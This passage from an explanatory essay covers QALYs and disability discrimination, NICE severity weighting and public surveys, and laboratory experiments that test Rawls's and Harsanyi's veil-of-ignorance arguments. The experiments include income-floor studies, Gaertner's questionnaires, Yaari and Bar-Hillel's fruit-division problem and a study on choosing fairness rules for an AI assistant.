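Disabled people had reason to worry about such guidance. NICE told English doctors to assess adults on admission with a frailty scale, on which people who need help with daily life score badly. Within days, after protests, it said doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. An older Alabama plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators. The state withdrew it in April 2020 after federal civil rights officials intervened.

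### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

The philosopher John Harris had made a similar complaint about QALYs in 1987. Suppose two 40-year-olds need the same heart operation and would each live another 30 years. One would be in full health, while the other uses a wheelchair and has a condition that the public rates at 0.6. The operation would give the first patient 30 QALYs and the second 18. Harris called this *double jeopardy* because the second patient has already had the bad luck to be disabled, and the disability now also weakens their claim to be kept alive.

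Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that, behind a veil of ignorance, a self-interested person who didn't know whether she would be disabled would want the operation to go to whoever had more to gain. This is Harsanyi's argument, and it is open to the same reply, that the actual disabled patient never had the prospect of benefit for which she is asked to give up her life.

A more practical defence is that NICE assesses treatments, not individual patients. If the NHS funds the heart operation, both patients can have it. This answers the worst of Harris's examples, but not the case of a drug for people who are disabled by the disease it treats. If the drug prolongs their lives at a quality of 0.6, then at a limit of £25,000 per QALY each extra year is worth £15,000, compared with £25,000 for a year in full health.

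If every year of life counted as 1, however, curing paralysis would gain nothing. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports a compromise measure alongside the QALY that gives added years the same value for everybody and still counts improvements in health during the years patients would have lived anyway. But on this measure, ten added years in constant pain score as highly as ten without pain.

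American law has increasingly restricted the use of QALYs. In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's revised plan because its ranking relied partly on a telephone survey in which residents rated life with various impairments. The government said this undervalued disabled people's lives and violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings and got approval the next year. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A 2024 federal regulation prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from denying or limiting care using measures that discount the value of extending life because of disability.

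England has kept the QALY and requires committees to respect equality law. People still disagree about who should rate ill health. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, a study of how lay people understand severity, notes that the ratings normally come from people who don't have the condition. The usual justification is that the public pays for the service.

Changing the ratings would help some disabled people more than others. If the public rates life with a condition at 0.8 instead of 0.6, prolonging that life counts for more, but curing the condition gains only 0.2 a year instead of 0.4. NICE decided in August 2026 to adopt a new set of ratings. In its consultation, NICE acknowledged that the new ratings might disadvantage people with some chronic and disabling conditions, and said it would use the existing flexibility in its methods to limit the harm. Lamb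 (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that patients could lose access to medicines that improve life without extending it.

A majority of Norway's parliamentary committee had a related concern about the health service counting a treatment's effect on people's ability to work. Patients who could return to a job would move ahead of those who never could, and the majority feared that this would undermine equal treatment.

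### What does the public want?

People generally say they want some priority for severe illness. The largest recent British figures come from the Office of Health Economics report *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. It surveyed 990 people using *person trade-offs*, which ask how many patients in one group would have to benefit to match a given number in another. If someone thinks helping 100 severely ill patients is as good as giving the same benefit to 170 mildly ill ones, the severe group has a weight of 1.7.

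Respondents regarded a condition as severe once it took away about half of a patient's future health, whereas NICE starts giving extra weight at 85 percent. The value they gave to treatment rose quickly with severity, then levelled off at about 1.7 once the loss passed 65 percent. The drug industry's trade body paid for the survey, and its members would gain from lower cut-offs. But the levelling-off does not support the industry's case for higher weights, and it is hard to reconcile with absolute priority for the worst-off.

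People may also answer surveys differently when they learn that other patients would lose care. In 2025 NICE commissioned ten hours of workshops for 30 members of the public, 23 of whom attended all four sessions. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions should get extra weight. After learning that new drugs displace other patients' care, many became more cautious and wanted NICE to use the weight rarely, for highly effective treatments. Committees had applied it in 35 percent of their decisions over two and a half years. The group was too small to represent the country, but its members had time to consider the effect on other patients, which surveys can easily leave out.

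The participants also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale. The weight jumps from 1.2 at a shortfall of 17.9 QALYs to 1.7 at a shortfall of 18. The Norwegian working group had decided against a continuous scale because it would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

Support for extra weight at the end of life is weaker. In 2013 Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed budget between groups of patients, and found support for favouring patients with severe disease but not patients at the end of life. OHE reports that British studies have typically found no evidence for an end-of-life premium. *Economic evaluations in the palliative and end-of-life care settings*, a systematic review, describes the international results as inconsistent, and another review, *Methodological challenges and potential solutions for economic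 evaluations*, finds little empirical support for the extra weight. Most participants in NICE's workshops opposed extra weight for drugs that prolong the lives of older people, and many thought palliative care mattered more.

NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger study to measure what weights the public would choose. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the main phase began in January 2026, and the final report should appear by the end of 2027.

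## What do people choose when they do not know their own place?

NICE's surveys and workshops asked people how a health service should treat other patients. Rawls and Harsanyi wanted to know what people would choose for themselves if they didn't know who they would be, and each answered by reasoning about an imaginary chooser. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked real people versions of this question.

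We can't use the results to decide which principle is right. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) point out in their review of the field, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, that a view doesn't become ethically acceptable just because most people hold it. But Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about how rational people would reason behind a veil of ignorance, and we can check whether anyone reasons that way.

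Laboratory experiments are only a rough test of these arguments. Rawls's parties choose for a whole life and have no probabilities, whereas a student in a laboratory chooses for an afternoon's pay, remembers who she is and usually knows her odds. If she rejects the difference principle, Rawls can reply that she was not in the original position. This reply is less useful to Harsanyi, because his observer knows the odds and reasons about them as a sensible person would in everyday life.

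### A floor under incomes

The best-known experiments began with Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. They gave small groups of students, usually five, a choice of four principles for distributing income:

- the highest possible income for the poorest (the difference principle, applied to income)
- the highest average income
- the highest average income, as long as nobody falls below a floor set by the group
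- the highest average income, as long as the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit set by the group

Participants first practised alone. Each picked a principle, which selected one of several income distributions, and then drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income. On one slip, someone in the lowest class got $1.30 under the first principle and would have got 60 cents under the second.

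Each group then discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and tried to reach a unanimous decision by secret ballot. Members could also propose other principles. If they agreed, the organisers used their principle to select a distribution and assigned everyone a class at random. If they didn't, the organisers picked a distribution at random. Participants didn't know in advance which distributions were available, so at this stage they were somewhat closer to Rawls's parties than most laboratory subjects are.

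Most groups chose the highest average income with a floor under the lowest incomes. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, 25 of 27 groups and 109 of 149 individuals did so in one of the team's two 1987 papers. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer report on 81 groups in Canada, the United States and Poland. About 78 percent chose the average with a floor, ten groups chose the average alone, a few limited the gap between rich and poor, and only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible.

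A Polish team ran the experiment in Warsaw while Poland still had a communist government. Of the twelve groups that reached agreement, nine chose the average with a floor. Another seven failed to agree, but the organisers had stopped the discussion after five minutes. Every group that could talk for as long as it liked reached a unanimous decision.

Some versions of the experiment should have made the difference principle more attractive. Frohlich and Oppenheimer lowered the worst incomes and raised the best ones. They also gave some participants a $40 credit and let the group's principle determine how much each would lose, since people usually dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. In another version they removed every mention of justice from the instructions. The 81 groups include those from all these versions.

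The floors that groups set were fairly low. In North America they averaged about $11,000 a year, just above the $10,000 that the experimenters treated as the poverty level. Polish groups set an average of nearly $20,000. Two of the distributions from the practice material show how much this matters:

| | Lowest income | Highest income | Average, if all five classes are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
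| Distribution 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Distribution 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

The difference principle selects distribution 4. A floor of $11,000 excludes neither distribution 1 nor distribution 4, so the principle most North American groups chose would select distribution 1, as it would with no floor. These groups wanted to rule out poverty, and once they had done so they were willing to let the poorest have $3,000 less for the sake of a higher average. Their principle is close to the mixed view that Rawls argued against in the *Restatement*.

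The recorded discussions support this reading. Participants worried that without a floor people would starve or turn to crime, and that a high floor would discourage work. One liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty". Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who objected in 1973 that Rawls's arguments justify only insuring against calamity, as we insure a house against fire.

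The results bear less clearly on Harsanyi's view. Frohlich and Oppenheimer count the ten groups that chose to maximise average income as his supporters, but he recommended maximising average *utility*, which rises more when extra money goes to the poor than when it goes to the rich. Participants who imagined living on these incomes might therefore have wanted an income floor for Harsanyi's reasons. His theory gives them hardly any reason to want one if they were thinking only of the few dollars they would take home.

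Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that agreement under impartial conditions gives the floor principle a claim to be fair, and they stress that differences in background between Polish and North American students didn't predict what groups chose. But the participants brought their opinions about welfare and hard work with them, and argued about who deserved help. Agreement is weaker evidence of fairness when people already share some of these opinions than when they have to set them aside.

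### Choosing for yourself and judging for others

Harsanyi thought that an impartial moral judgement is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Yoram Amiel and colleagues tested this in 2009 with an imaginary country of five regions, each with a different income. They asked some people to judge two income distributions as outside observers, and others to imagine they had an equal chance of living in each region. In most places, though not among students in Israel, the outside observers were more likely to agree that moving income from a richer region to a poorer one was an improvement.

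Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert found a similar difference in 2004, when they asked students to compare two firms that each offered a hundred graduates jobs at three levels of pay. Only 10 to 13 percent of the students gave answers that fitted expected utility theory. Harsanyi could again call the other students irrational, but if people judge differently as observers than as choosers behind a veil, he also has to explain why their choices behind the veil are the moral ones.

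In a more detailed comparison in 2009, Stefan Traub and colleagues asked students in Hannover to rank twelve distributions of income among five people. Some ranked them behind a veil and others as planners with no stake in the result, and the rankings determined what some participants were paid. The table shows five of the distributions, with incomes in thousands. Higher scores mean higher rankings.

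| Incomes | Lowest | Average | Score behind a veil | Score as a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 35, 45, 90 | 35 | 48 | 9.67 | 8.80 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 35 | 47 | 9.40 | 8.65 |
| 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 20 | 30 | 6.45 | 6.03 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 5.50 | 5.30 |
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 0 | 64 | 3.37 | 4.02 |

The students ranked the two distributions with the highest minimum at the top, and ranked the one with the highest average poorly because somebody gets nothing. Both results seem to support Rawls. But the students also preferred incomes between 20 and 40 to an equal 30, although the minimum is lower and the average is the same. Someone following the difference principle would choose the equal distribution, and so would a utilitarian who thinks that money matters more to the poor. Some of the students apparently like a degree of inequality, or the chance of earning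 more than others.

People's choices also depend on the options they are given. In 2017, Daniel Müller and Sander Renes offered a large and varied group of Germans several divisions. Half chose the equal division, 40 percent chose the one with the highest minimum, and only 10 percent tried to maximise the total.

Experiments have also examined envy, which Rawls excluded from the original position and Arrow thought might belong there. In 2002 Steven Beckman and colleagues had groups in four countries vote on changes that would make somebody richer and nobody poorer. Behind a veil, people opposed such changes about 10 percent of the time. When they knew their own positions, opposition rose, reaching a high of 28 percent in China. The veil therefore seems to remove some envy even if we don't assume it away.

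### Help for a disabled person or schooling for gifted children

Wulf Gaertner, an economist at the University of Osnabrück, spent years asking students a question very similar to Harsanyi's question about the mathematician. A small society can spend some money either on helping a disabled person learn a few basic things, so that she no longer depends completely on others in parts of daily life, or on teaching an intelligent child languages and science. The disabled person is worse off than the child either way.

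Students who chose the disabled person then had to consider the same sum paying for two children, then three, then four. The difference principle favours her in every case. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, reports the answers of economics and business students at Osnabrück:

| Year | Students | Help her rather than one child | Help her in all four cases | Switch to the children as their number grows |
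|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 92% | 72% | 20% |
| 1990 | 93 | 90% | 58% | 32% |
| 1993 | 81 | 88% | 49% | 38% |
| 2002 | 80 | 88% | 40% | 46% |
| 2003 | 99 | 86% | 32% | 52% |

Harsanyi expected common sense to favor the gifted pupil, but large majorities in every year of Gaertner's surveys sided with the disabled person. In Harsanyi's version, however, the training would help the disabled person only slightly, whereas in Gaertner's the person gains some independence. A utilitarian could easily value that independence more than one child's lessons.

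The students who switched are more of a problem for Rawls. In 2003, 86 percent preferred to help the disabled person when one child would lose out, 61 percent when two would, and 39 percent when three would. The students who switched accept priority for the worse-off between two people but don't extend it to groups of every size, and Sen doubted that same extension in Hammond's theorem. They are adding up the children's gains, as utilitarians and prioritarians do.

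Differences in who took part don't seem to explain the falling support for the disabled person. The fall remains when Gaertner controls for age, sex, work experience and family background. He suggests that students had become more worried about German education after years of underfunded universities and poor results in international tests. Several students wrote that education makes the whole country richer. If he is right, they were considering benefits to other people, which Harsanyi's example leaves out.

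Gaertner asked the same students about a poor country that has just got rid of a dictator. An international group of banks offers it a large loan if its workers give up the right to strike and the free choice of occupation. In 1989, 74 percent rejected the loan no matter how many other groups would benefit, and by 2003 only 36 percent did. This counts against Rawls's strict priority of liberty more than against the difference principle. Rawls did allow, however, that a poor society might accept some limits on freedom if they eventually led to equal liberty for all.

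These students, all at a German university, judged as outsiders rather than from behind a veil of ignorance. Their answers show which claims people find stronger, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants also had to think about what might happen to themselves.

### The same fruit, needed or merely liked

Arrow worried about people who benefit unusually little from what they are given. In *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked how we should divide things with such a person, and whether it matters why he benefits so little. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who answered the question at the end of their entrance examination.

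Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit. Both care only about the vitamin. If Jones takes all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, they get 1,200 and 600 milligrams, which is the highest possible total. If Jones then gives Smith four grapefruit, they get 800 each, which is the highest possible minimum.

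In another version, nobody needs the vitamin, and the same numbers describe tastes instead. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's number and asked different people about each version.

| Smith's number (Jones's is 100) | Described as | Chose the highest minimum | Chose the highest total |
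|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Need | 82% | 2% |
| 50 | Taste | 28% | 35% |
| 20 | Need | 82% | 3% |
| 20 | Taste | 6% | 47% |
| 9.1 | Need | 38% | 12% |

If we apply utilitarianism or the difference principle to these numbers alone, we can't distinguish a need from a taste. Most people do distinguish them, and they agree with Sen, and with Rawls's reply to Arrow about the claret lover, that a person's satisfaction is the wrong measure of what he can claim.

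The answers about need also give a rough idea of how much total benefit people will give up to help the worse-off person. When Smith's number is 50, moving from the division with the highest total to equal shares means Jones loses two milligrams for each one that Smith gains. When it is 20, Jones loses five. Four out of five respondents accepted both rates. When it is 9.1, Jones loses 1,000 milligrams so that Smith can gain 91, or eleven for one, and most respondents refused. Many of those who refused chose a division in between, such as giving Jones half the grapefruit. Five for one is a far higher rate than the weights of 1.7 and 3 that England and Norway use for severe illness, but nobody loses treatment when respondents divide vitamins in a puzzle.

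Even when both people have needs, the way those needs are described affects what respondents choose. In a further version, each fruit contains a different vitamin. Smith needs only the one in avocados, while Jones needs the one in grapefruit and a little of the other to absorb it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the amounts so that the two men could end up with the same pairs of benefits as in the first version. This time 37 percent chose the highest minimum and 38 percent the highest total. A likely reason is that the highest total comes from giving Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith has no use for, and dividing the avocados equally. Many respondents may have seen that as fair without caring about the total.

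### More lives saved, or more help for the worst-off

Two groups of psychologists recently used the veil in similar ways and seem to have reached opposite results. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One asked about pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley to save five people. Participants were more likely to approve of pushing him if they had first considered what they would want given an equal chance of being any of the six. The same kind of exercise made people more willing to give to the more effective of two charities and to support self-driving cars that minimise deaths.

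During the pandemic, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients, who had more years left to live. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it if they first imagined not knowing their own age.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, asked participants to choose a rule for an AI assistant in a harvesting game, which they either played or read about. Some players had much better positions than others, and the assistant could either help the worst-placed player or maximize the total harvest. Participants who didn't know their own position chose the rule for the worst-placed player more often than those who did. They also mentioned fairness more often, and their attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the choice.

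These results can be reconciled fairly easily. On the footbridge, somebody dies whatever we do. If death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the six people get (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) if we push the man and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) if we don't. The lowest figure is 0 either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of pushing, which utilitarianism also favours. In the ventilator case, both principles favour the younger patient, who by dying would have the shorter life and lose more years. Huang and her colleagues were comparing the greater good with rules against doing harm and with people's self-interest, so we can't use their results to decide between Harsanyi and Rawls.

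In the harvesting game, by contrast, the two rules do conflict, but participants could choose only between those two, and neither guaranteed a floor. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a miserable result will pick the rule for the worst-off if it is the only protection available. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could also choose a guaranteed floor, which offered protection while giving up less average income, and most of them did.

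### Health behind a veil

Health services usually ask the public to judge as outsiders, for example through the person trade-offs in OHE's survey of severity. In 2005 José Luis Pinto-Prades and José María Abellán-Perpiñán compared this method with a veil of ignorance, with 300 people from the Barcelona area. The two methods gave very different values for the same health states. People who judged as outsiders gave more weight to preventing deaths than did people who imagined they might be any of the patients.

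If that is typical, a health service that wants to know how much weight to give the worst-off must first decide which question to ask. Harsanyi would ask people to choose without knowing their own place. But a person who wants to save others from dying may be expressing a duty to them, and she doesn't have to give up that duty just because she would take the same risk for herself.

Other researchers have asked outsiders about gaps in health between rich and poor. They measure aversion to such gaps with a number equal to Arrow's *a* plus 1, so the difference principle is again the limit as the number goes to infinity. In 2011, Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya estimated this number at 29. At that value, if poor people can expect 60 healthy years and rich people 75, a small gain for the poor counts about 650 times as much as the same gain for the rich. This is nearly the absolute priority that Harsanyi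 thought nobody could accept, although the respondents were probably reacting to poverty as well as illness.

The figure drops when people think for longer. Matthew Robson, Richard Cookson and colleagues showed a small number of participants what their first answers implied, or played them a video in which characters argued for different views. The participants' aversion was around 10, which makes a gain for the poor in the same example worth about nine times as much as a gain for the rich.
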